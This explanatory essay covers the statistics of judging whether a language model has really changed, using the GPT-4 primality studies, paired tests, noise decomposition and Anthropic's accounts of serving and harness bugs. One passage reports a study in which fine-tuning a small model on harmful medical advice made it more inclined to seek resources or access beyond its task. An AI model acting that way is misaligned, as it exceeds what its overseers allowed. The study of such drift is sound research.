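# How to tell whether a change on some tasks reflects a change in the whole AI model

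## What does it mean to say that a model has changed?

A large language model is a program that turns text into more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Companies that sell access to these models revise them often, sometimes without changing the product name. Outsiders see only the answers, so an evaluator (a customer, a researcher, a government institute) tests the model on a limited set of tasks at two dates, compares the scores, and has to infer how its performance has changed on all the tasks that nobody tested. This is hard because quite different events can produce the same drop in a score.

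In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published the best-known attempt to show whether a model had changed, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They asked each version 500 questions like "Is 17077 a prime number?" and told it to think step by step before answering yes or no. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. The average length of GPT-4's answers also fell, from 821 characters to fewer than four. Over the same period GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many users had suspected for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse, and its results seemed to confirm this.

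Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the questions were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They added 500 composite numbers (numbers that have divisors besides 1 and themselves) and found that the model's default answer had flipped: the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", whatever the number. The June version's 2.4% accuracy was already a hint of this, since a model that had lost the ability and guessed at random would have got about half the questions right. The step-by-step working made less difference than one might expect, because in many responses the model listed the divisors to try and then declared, without dividing, that none of them worked.

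Retellings often leave out the October 2023 revision, in which Chen and colleagues used 1,000 numbers, half of them prime and half composite. On this set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which would give a score of about 50% on any evenly split set, so the diagnosis of a default answer holds for June. It doesn't fully hold for March, because guessing would not produce a score of 84%. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got roughly 70% of the composites right as well. Narayanan and Kapoor had found that it called nearly every composite prime, but they had used harder composites, products of two primes with no factor below 30, so that shortcuts such as checking the last digit would fail. The March version did something useful on easier composites that the June version did not,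 but neither version did so on the hard ones.

### Four explanations for one drop

An item is a single task, such as "Is 17077 a prime number?", and a run is one attempt at it. A slice is a set of items of one kind, such as primality questions. The target population is the full range of tasks the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, and it is nearly always too large to test in full. A probe is a short, inexpensive test, often repeated, that checks whether a model still behaves as before.

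Evaluators also rarely test the weights alone. They send requests to an endpoint, the address of a served model, and the provider can swap the weights, settings or hardware behind that address without changing the address itself. A harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and settings, usually sits between the user and the endpoint.

When a score on some slice moves, then, there are four candidate explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

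- Noise. Models answer the same item differently from run to run, and a different draw of items would have given a different average anyway. Chen and colleagues checked the run-to-run part on a set of opinion-survey questions. GPT-3.5's March version disagreed with itself on 2.8% of them when they ran it twice, and the June version on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of its answers changed, which is well beyond what rerunning explains.
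- A task-specific change, which belongs to one slice and does not carry over to others. A new default answer to primality questions would be a clean example.
- A shared change, meaning a change (or part of one) that is common to all tasks in the target population. Chen and colleagues leaned some way towards this reading. They argued that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general and that this partly explained its falls on separate tasks.
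- A change in the system that delivers the model, with the weights untouched. Complaints about Anthropic's models in 2025 and 2026 turned largely on this possibility.

The last of these can be large. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which models try to reproduce published research. The score was low partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After staff fixed such faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. An outsider who saw only the two scores might well have concluded that the second came from a new generation of model.

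Jo and Wilson (2026), in the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, put several of these influences into one line. They write the score on item $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability at the item, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of how the evaluator phrased it, $r(h)$ is the effect of settings such as temperature (how random the choice of words is), $g(c)$ is the effect of context such as the standing instructions that precede a user's message, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. The dots stand for any other effects. Jo and Wilson argue that the middle terms are systematic, so they do not average out as random error does.

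The formula describes a single evaluation. When one subtracts the score at one date from the score at another, the phrasing term does not necessarily cancel, even if the evaluator keeps the wording fixed. This is because $s$ describes how a particular model reacts to a phrasing, and a new version may react differently to the same words. This is more or less what happened with the primes. When told to "think step by step", GPT-4 wrote a page of working in March and only "No" in June. Everything under the evaluator's control stayed the same, but the drop in the score still did not cleanly measure a drop in $\theta$.

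The choice of items matters as much as the wording. Anthropic's engineers recommend testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. For example, a model that searches the web for everything would get full marks on a test made up only of questions that call for a search. A test of five hundred primes has the same defect, because a model that calls every number prime would get full marks.

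### Averages and standard errors

Suppose an evaluator puts 100 physics questions to a model, one run each, and gives a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gets 80 right, so the average is 0.80. The individual scores spread around that average with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$. Dividing by the square root of the number of items gives the standard error,

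$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.04,$$

or four percentage points. Roughly speaking, this is how far the average would typically stray from its long-run value if the evaluator kept drawing new sets of 100 questions from the same pool. Now a new version arrives and gets 76 right out of another 100. A fall of four points looks like news, but it is no bigger than the ordinary wobble in either average. Quadrupling the number of items would only halve the standard error, which is why small changes are expensive to confirm.

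That account treats the test questions as a draw from a larger pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two quantities that evaluators tend to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of questions like them. The formula above suits generalized accuracy. It overstates the uncertainty for someone who cares only about those 100 questions, because chance in which questions were drawn then no longer matters. NIST's summary of the work notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, even though both comparisons use the same data.

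### Different outputs, different performance, different model

Someone who says that a model has changed may mean that its outputs differ at all, that its performance differs on some tasks, or that its performance differs across the target population. People arguing about whether a model "got worse" often switch between these meanings, usually from a narrower one to a broader one.

A model's outputs can change while its performance stays about the same. Sentences may be reworded or explanations may get longer, but even many of the final answers can change with little effect on the score. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 questions from the US medical licensing exam, 27.9% of its answers changed between March and June, but its accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. The June version had corrected some old mistakes and made about as many new ones. Someone comparing the two versions'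 answers would find a large change, while someone comparing their accuracy would find almost none, and both would be right.

Performance can likewise fall on some tasks while the average over the population rises. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, ten times each on successive versions of two small open models. The items were split equally between physics, law, psychology and economics. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 the average rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, yet in physics more items got reliably worse than got reliably better, so someone who had tested only physics would have got the direction of the overall change wrong. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 the average rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, and law was the subject where more items got reliably worse than better. The study shows that such reversals happen, but it is weak evidence of how often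 they happen in the largest models, because it is a single-author preprint about models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and its counts by subject leave out the many items that both versions always got right or always got wrong.

The implication does run the other way. A population average cannot move unless performance moves on at least some tasks, and performance cannot move unless some outputs differ. (Whether anyone can see it is a separate matter. A fall of one point on every task in the population would disappear inside the four-point standard error of each 100-item slice.)

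A change in "the whole model" is undefined until someone names the target population of tasks. If an update raises scores in law, psychology and economics by four points each and lowers physics by four, an evaluator who weights the four subjects equally will report a rise of two points. But for a physics department that sends 70% of its requests in physics and 10% in each of the other subjects, the model is 1.6 points worse. Both results are correct, and more data won't reconcile them because they describe different populations. The disagreement over whether GPT-4 had got worse at telling primes from composites was partly of this kind, since the answer depends on which composites are included.

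Even after an evaluator has named the population, a change in its average doesn't show that all its items changed in the same way. As Cacioli notes, an average gain of two points could mean that every item improved a little, that a few improved greatly and the rest didn't change, or that large gains slightly outweighed large losses. Only the first case would give an evaluator reason to expect the same gain on an untested task.

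### Ability, willingness and format

A score can also fall across many tasks without any loss of ability. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same 50 easy programming problems, told them to return only code, and submitted the unedited responses to an online judge. The judge accepted 52% of the March answers and 10% of the June ones. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the submissions invalid. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June figure rose to 70%, 18 points above the March figure, which stayed at 52%.

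A model's willingness to do what it is asked can change just as sharply. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions on the opinion survey in March and 22.1% in June, having begun to reply that as an AI it had no personal opinions. In a test of whether the model would put a yes or no inside square brackets, compliance dropped from 99.5% to 0.5%, apparently in large part because the June version used the brackets but capitalised the word.

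A harness can magnify the effect of such details. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside an off-the-shelf agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions, and its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In the example they give, the March version found the right answer, but the agent could not parse the reply and returned an error message. The higher score is therefore poor evidence of a thirtyfold gain in knowledge.

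Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model may have without displaying it, from behaviour, which is what a given prompt brings out. They tied capability to pre-training, the long and costly first stage of training, and behaviour to the cheaper fine-tuning that follows. That division was clearer in 2023 than it is now, because developers now do a good deal of their reasoning and coding training after pre-training. When performance drops, an evaluator can still test whether the capability remains by stripping the formatting or rephrasing the request, then running the items again. If performance recovers, the model had the ability all along, but a continued failure doesn't show that the ability is gone, because the evaluator may not have found the right prompt.

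A change in format or willingness still affects the people who depend on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that frustrated users will find little comfort in hearing that the capability still exists and merely needs new prompts. Software that feeds the model's code directly into another program will break even if the capability remains. The scoring rule therefore has to depend on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator should strip out the formatting marks before grading to test whether GPT-4 can still program, but should leave them in to test whether a product built on it still works.

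## Is the change on the slice larger than noise?

On 12 April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench benchmark, posted on X that "CLAUDE OPUS 4.6 IS NERFED" (quoted in Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*). A week earlier, Anthropic's model had scored 83.3% and ranked second on the benchmark's hallucination test, which checks whether a model makes things up. On the retest it scored 68.3% and ranked tenth. The post spread widely, and according to VentureBeat it became one of the main supports for the claim that Anthropic had degraded the model.

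Paul Calcraft, an outside software and AI researcher, called this "incredibly bad science". The first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both runs included, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%. (The earlier run has two scores, 83.3% and 87.6%, probably because one is an accuracy and the other some kind of graded score.) Calcraft attributed most of the swing to a single fabrication on a task that BridgeMind had not repeated. He probably meant the 2.2-point fall on the shared tasks, although VentureBeat took him to mean the larger change between the full runs. One bad answer among 30 equally weighted tasks can lower the average by at most 3.3 points, while a 13-point loss on one of six tasks would produce the whole 2.2-point fall.

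Calcraft's reply shows that the 15-point drop is not good evidence that the model got worse. Four fifths of the tasks in the retest were new, so the drop mixes any change in the model with a change in the test's difficulty. But the reply doesn't show that the model stayed the same. With only six repeated tasks, each scored right or wrong, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 15 points. Even if graded scores have a somewhat smaller error, a real fall of ten points could easily have gone unseen. Anthropic had also confirmed that it moved the model's default effort setting to medium in March, so users had a reason apart from BridgeBench to suspect a change.

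### Prediction noise and data noise

Calcraft objected both to the missing repeats and to the different tasks. Without repeats nobody can gauge the prediction noise, the run-to-run part of the variation in a score, and a change of tasks brings in data noise, the part that comes from the draw of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them with a standard result called the law of total variance. If $A(x,\epsilon)$ is the model's score on item $x$ in a run with random seed $\epsilon$, then

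$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term on the right is the data variance, which measures how much the items differ in their average scores over many runs. The second term is the prediction variance, which measures how much a single item's score varies between runs, averaged over the items. Dividing either term by the number of items and taking the square root gives a standard error.

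A model that gets the same half of the items right on every run and a model that has an even chance on every item will both score about 50%. Both have a total variance of 0.25, so the simple formula gives them the same standard error. But the first model's noise is all data noise, and running it again will reproduce the same score, while the second's is all prediction noise, which averaging enough runs will make negligible.

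Real models fall in between. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Averaging $K$ runs per item divides only the prediction variance by $K$, so two runs remove a third of the total variance, four runs remove half, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds.

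Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers with less computation. That would test the model at a setting users may not have, and it may only move the noise from prediction noise to data noise. On true-or-false questions, for instance, temperature zero turns a 60% chance of the right answer into certainty and a 40% chance into certain failure. In Miller's example this triples the data variance, which rerunning can't reduce. Wang found a milder version of this on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where data noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

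Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers either. Computers round numbers at each step, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so the same model can give different responses on different hardware. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which reasoning models' accuracy shifted by up to 9% under optimisations that in theory change nothing.

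When another AI model grades the replies, its inconsistency also adds noise, though perhaps not much. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a grader labeled 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The grader accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the paper's comparisons, and the tested models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest.

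### Comparing the same items

Suppose an evaluator has a slice of 50 items and runs each once on the old version of a model and once on the new. The old version gets 40 right and the new one 35, a fall of ten points. If the evaluator knows only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.086,$$

or 8.6 points. The fall is only slightly larger than that.

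This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of items. They came from the same set, and a paired comparison, which analyses the difference item by item, makes use of that. Say the results break down like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 33 | 7 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 8 |

The new version lost seven items (negative flips) and gained two. Each lost item counts as $-1$, each gained item as $+1$ and the other 41 as 0. The variance of those 50 numbers is $9/50 - 0.1^2 = 0.17$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.17/50}$, or about 5.8 points. This is smaller than the unpaired standard error because the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If their successes were unrelated, we would expect about 12 lost items and 7 gained. The net fall would still be five items, but the paired standard error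 would rise to 8.6 points, the same as the unpaired one.

With so few flips, an exact calculation is better than a standard error. If neither version is better on the slice, each of the nine flipped items was as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of seven or more losses is then 46/512, or about 9%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.18. Kübler and colleagues build their method on this calculation, an exact form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. They use the one-sided figure, here 9%, because they test only whether a model has got worse. An evaluator may do the same if they chose the direction before seeing the results.

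A net loss of five items could not have reached the usual 5% threshold in the two-sided test, no matter how many items were lost and gained. Even five losses and no gains would give a p-value of 0.06. With 100 items and the same proportions (14 lost and 4 gained), the p-value would be 0.03.

A p-value of 0.18 is also poor evidence that nothing changed. The rough 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from a gain of about one point to a fall of about 21. Kaplan recommends stating the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For these 50 items that is about 16 points, so the slice is too small to reliably detect a ten-point change. When a comparison finds no significant change, he also reports the smallest range around zero that contains its 90% interval, so that readers can see how large a change the data still allow.

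Pairing matters most when the two versions are nearly identical. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a copy that stored some of its working numbers at lower precision. The copy's accuracy over several benchmarks was 0.79% lower. This drop was within the error bars when they treated the two scores as independent, but had a p-value of about 0.00002 when they compared the answers item by item. They calculate that when accuracy is near 50% and about one item in ten changes from right to wrong or the reverse, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

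Wang applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, for most benchmarks, the difference contained more prediction noise than data noise. This is because an item's difficulty is common to both models and largely cancels in the subtraction, while the models' run-to-run variation is independent and adds up. Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, and the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. For models trained from the same starting point, the data part was about a sixth of the prediction part on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix.

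Repeats and pairing work best together. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Wang estimates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach the 5% significance threshold if the evaluator neither pairs the items nor averages over repeats. Doing one of these lowers the required difference to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Wang offers a rule of thumb for when only average scores are published: the paired standard error of a difference is roughly the standard error of a single model's score. In the 50-item example, the rule gives 5.7 points, close to the 5.8 calculated from the flips. The rule is based only on tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang notes exceptions, such as multiple-choice tests where models barely beat guessing.

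If both rounds of answers came from an unchanged model, the true difference on every item is zero. The data term in the decomposition is then zero too, and enough repeats will shrink the observed difference towards zero. A difference that remains after enough repeats is therefore a real change in what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, even on six items. A claim about generalized accuracy, NIST's other quantity, still needs more items.

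### Related items and small slices

These calculations assume that each item is a separate piece of evidence, which is often false. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about just 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several questions about it. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add to the usual variance a term for how strongly scores within a group move together. If they move in perfect step, the whole group counts as one item. For Anthropic models on DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, so ignoring the grouping would have made the measurement look three times as precise as it was. The ratio of clustered to ordinary standard error was 1.9 on MGSM, which poses each of 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test. The same problem arises when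 a test includes several paraphrases of one question or counts repeated runs of an item as separate items. The paired formula also has a clustered version, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides such calculations.

Small slices also make the usual error bars less reliable. These error bars rest on the central limit theorem, which makes the error in an average roughly bell-shaped when the sample is large. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of various sizes and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they did worse. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean there is no uncertainty about the model's accuracy.

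They recommend either the Wilson interval, which stays sensible near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. The ordinary formula's shortfall is mild at 100 items, and Wang accepts the formula above roughly that size, but it can mislead badly on a slice of 10 or 20. Clustering makes the problem worse. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small tests with grouped questions, even the clustered formula gave intervals that were too narrow.

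Better formulas make error bars more accurate, but the bars can still be wide. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, assuming no prediction noise and a moderate correlation between the two models' scores. With 198 questions, one run each and realistic prediction noise, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points. Ten runs per question reduce it to 7.5. Many of the slices people argue about have fewer than 198 questions, and these will often be too small to show whether a change is larger than noise.

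### The slice that fell most

So far, the evaluator has chosen one slice in advance. More often, evaluators test many slices and then look for the one that moved. Suppose a model has not changed and an evaluator tests 20 slices independently, each at the 5% level. The chance of no false alarms is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%.

Kaplan put the same set of questions twice to each of 40 model configurations and compared the two rounds. The true difference was zero every time, but in two of the 40 comparisons the 95% interval excluded zero, as expected at a 5% error rate. Someone who saw only one of those two comparisons would have had what looked like good evidence that an unchanged model had changed.

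The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 slices, each is tested at 0.25% rather than 5%, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5% whether or not the slices are independent. The stricter threshold also makes real drops harder to detect. A slice of 50 items run once would have to lose at least ten items and gain none. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) addresses the related problem of ranking several models at once. It compares six open models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects and finds that claims about which of two models was better held up only after accounting for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

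A correction works only if it counts every slice that somebody examined, including the ones that nobody mentions. This is a particular problem with complaints on social media. Thousands of users each watch their own kind of task, and those who notice a drop are the ones who post. Nobody knows by what number to divide. (Testing one slice again every week inflates the count in a similar way.)

Strict thresholds can also miss a small fall across all slices. If each of 20 slices falls by one standard error, no single slice comes close to crossing the threshold. Wang suggests dividing each difference by its standard error to get a z-score, then combining the scores. With equal weights, the combined score is the sum of the z-scores divided by the square root of their number. Twenty scores of $-1$ give $-20/\sqrt{20}$, or about $-4.5$, which is very strong evidence that the model got worse on at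 least some of those slices, though it doesn't establish that every one of them fell.

Picking out the slice that fell most exaggerates the size of the change as well as its significance. The old version is likely to have had a lucky run on that slice, or the new version an unlucky one, so the fall will usually be smaller on a retest. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. With 20 unchanged slices, each with a standard error of 5.8 points, the worst one will appear to fall by about 11 points on average. The ten-point fall in the 50-item example would therefore be ordinary if the evaluator had picked that slice as the worst of twenty.

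The overstatement occurs even when the change is real. Kaplan trained a small open model on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven kinds of alignment question. The overall score did not change, but answers about the model's own interests (whether it would seek more resources or access than its task needed) became less aligned by about 18 points. He then wrote new questions for the two kinds that had shifted most clearly and tested the model again. The drop on self-interest was now 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. The first estimate had a wide interval, from about 7 to 30, so the two results are compatible, and one case isn't enough to tell how much such estimates typically shrink. Still, an evaluator who had stopped after the first round would have reported a drop of about 18 points instead of 12.

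Shrinkage estimators make an allowance for this before anyone collects new data. They pull each slice's result towards the average of all the slices, and pull harder when the result is noisy. In a common version the estimate for slice $j$ is

$$\bar d + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}\,(d_j - \bar d),$$

where $d_j$ is the observed change on the slice, $\bar d$ is the average change over all slices, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true changes from slice to slice. Suppose that the average change is a fall of one point, $\tau$ is three points, and the worst slice fell by ten with a standard error of 5.8. The fraction is then about 0.21, and the estimate for that slice is a fall of 2.9 points. One can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance between slices, although with 20 slices the answer will be rough. The method also treats the slices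 as broadly alike. If the developer had retrained the model on one of them in particular, shrinkage could hide a real local change.

Testing a fresh sample from the suspect slice avoids this assumption. The evaluator draws new items, runs both versions on them, and estimates the change from the new results alone. Only one test is run, on one slice, so the ordinary 5% threshold applies. Rerunning only the seven lost items would make the fall seem smaller even if it was real, because some of those items will have failed through bad luck and will now come out right. Rerunning the new version on all 50 old items is better, but it doesn't remove any luck from the old version's scores.

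By the time anyone suspects that a deployed model has changed, the old version may no longer be available to run on new items. An evaluator who expects to need a fresh sample therefore has to run the current version in advance on more items than the first comparison will use, and set the extra results aside without looking at them.

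## Did the model change, or the system around it?

Even when a drop is too large to be noise, the model's weights may be unchanged. The cause matters because it determines which untested tasks are also affected. New weights can affect any task, a server fault affects only requests that reach the faulty machines, and a harness fault affects only people who use that harness. Outsiders seldom learn the cause, but Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two episodes, which let us compare what users saw with what the company says went wrong.

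### Three bugs in the servers

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

The longest-running problem was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming feature, which would let the model read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

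On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty setting that occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. A reply to an English question might contain Thai characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. In the same week, a change to the code that picks each next word exposed a bug in a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). The bug sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration. Whether it appeared depended on what other operations ran around it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could therefore succeed on one request and fail on the next, which an evaluator would probably have mistaken for prediction noise.

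Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final score doesn't change, and partly because it relied on noisy tests. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between cloud platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither service had the other two bugs.

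### How a small fault escapes

Take the routing error at its initial rate of 0.8%. If an evaluator sends 100 probes and each has the same independent chance of reaching a wrong server, the probability that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{100} \approx 0.55.$$

Nearly half of evaluators who sent 100 probes would never have encountered the fault. An evaluator would need about 373 probes for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

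Evaluators also need far more requests to detect the fault than to encounter it. Anthropic did not say how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. The average success rate over all requests would then fall by $0.008 \times 20 = 0.16$ points. For a model that normally gets 80% right, the standard error on 100 items is four points, 25 times as large. By Kaplan's rule of 2.8 standard errors, an evaluator would need about 490,000 independent requests to detect the fall reliably, even if they knew the old score exactly. At the worst hour's misrouting rate of 16%, the average would fall by 3.2 points and about 1,225 requests would be enough, but the evaluator would have to send them in or near that hour.

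Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. Probes in the same conversation are therefore not independent. If an evaluator sends all 100 probes in one conversation and they all go to the same server, the chance of encountering the fault drops from 55% to 0.8%. The expected loss is still 0.16 points, but 124 evaluators in 125 would see no loss and the other would see a 20-point loss. Splitting the probes into ten conversations of ten would raise the chance of encountering the fault to about 8%. This is again the problem of related items, here grouped by conversation, and the remedy is to start a new conversation for every probe.

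About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A programmer who sends hundreds of messages is quite likely to hit a rare fault, and sticky routing then kept some users on the wrong servers. One person could therefore truthfully report repeated problems while a colleague using the same model for the same kind of work saw none. This makes disagreement among users weak evidence that the complaints are unfounded.

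### Three changes that looked like one decline

In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company again found three causes, this time in the product, and said that the API, which developers call directly, was not affected.

| Change | In force | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Those on the default setting |
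| Bug that erased earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Those left idle for over an hour |
| Prompt limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | All on the models concerned |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. In its tests, medium effort had reduced intelligence only slightly.

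The bug came from an attempt to save money. Claude Code was supposed to delete a session's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model had a record of its edits but not of the reasons for them. Users noticed that it forgot things and repeated itself. A benchmark that opens a fresh session for each task would never trigger this bug, however many tasks it contained. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug because an internal experiment and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most of the sessions they tried.

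The prompt told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final reply. Several weeks of testing found no harm, but when a broader set of evaluations was run later, the prompt lowered scores on one of them by 3%.

Because the changes reached different users on different dates, the complaints added up to what looked like a single long decline. The dates can also rule explanations out. By Anthropic's account, none of the three changes was in force between 10 and 16 April, and BridgeMind announced its retest on 12 April. If it ran the test that day, the retest can't have caught any of them. (The end of the effort change is a little uncertain. Claude Code's release notes for 7 April, as VentureBeat reported them, restored high effort for business and API customers and did not mention individual subscribers.)

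### The session logs and Anthropic's reply

The most detailed complaint came before that report. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Its evidence came from *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, for which Ben Vanik (2026) had Claude analyse 6,852 of his session logs from 30 January to 1 April.

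The logs show a large change in behaviour. Until 12 February the model read 6.6 files per edit, and from 8 to 23 March it read 2.0. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The median length of its reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February. Claude Code stopped showing the reasoning text in March, so the lengths for later weeks are estimates based on a signature attached to each block. Where both were available, the two had a correlation of 0.97.

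Vanik concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to server load and had hidden the text so that customers wouldn't notice. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on 6 April and copied his answer to the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. He said that hiding the text changed only the display, and attributed the shorter reasoning to two new defaults. One was medium effort, and the other was "adaptive thinking", which since 9 February had let the model decide how long to reason. Users could override both, but Vanik had written in the thread shortly before Cherny posted there that he already had effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking turned off.

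Anthropic's April report showed that users were right in their main complaint, that the product had got worse. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, read the report the same way and placed the fault in the harness rather than the models. The report also counts against a theory that Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* had passed on a week earlier, that people had merely grown used to something that once felt magical. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Cherny was right that nobody had secretly weakened the model. But he had presented the matter largely as one of settings while the reasoning bug, by then 11 days old, was still active. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses.

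The April report does not explain Vanik's data, however. The decline in his data began in mid-February, before any of the three changes. The reasoning bug started a week before his logs end, and the length prompt came after they end. Only the lower default effort overlaps with much of his data, and he says he had overridden that setting.

Something else must have contributed. Adaptive thinking may have, if Vanik switched it off only after noticing a problem. Hours after his first reply, Cherny wrote that he had read five transcripts from a user whose requests all used high effort, and that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user said this helped enormously and another said it didn't help. The April report does not list adaptive thinking as a cause. An ordinary change of model may also have contributed. Anthropic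 released Opus 4.6 in February, so Vanik's earliest sessions must have run on an older model. The steepest fall in his weekly figures, from 21.8 reads per edit to 6.3, came between the last days of January and the first full week of February.

His work changed as well. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project, and in March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. One commenter in the thread pointed out that dozens of agents adding code that fast may have made the code harder to work on. The expansion came too late to explain what happened in February, but it makes the comparison with March harder to interpret. There is also little data from the good period, about 1,200 edits compared with about 15,000 in the sixteen days from 8 March.

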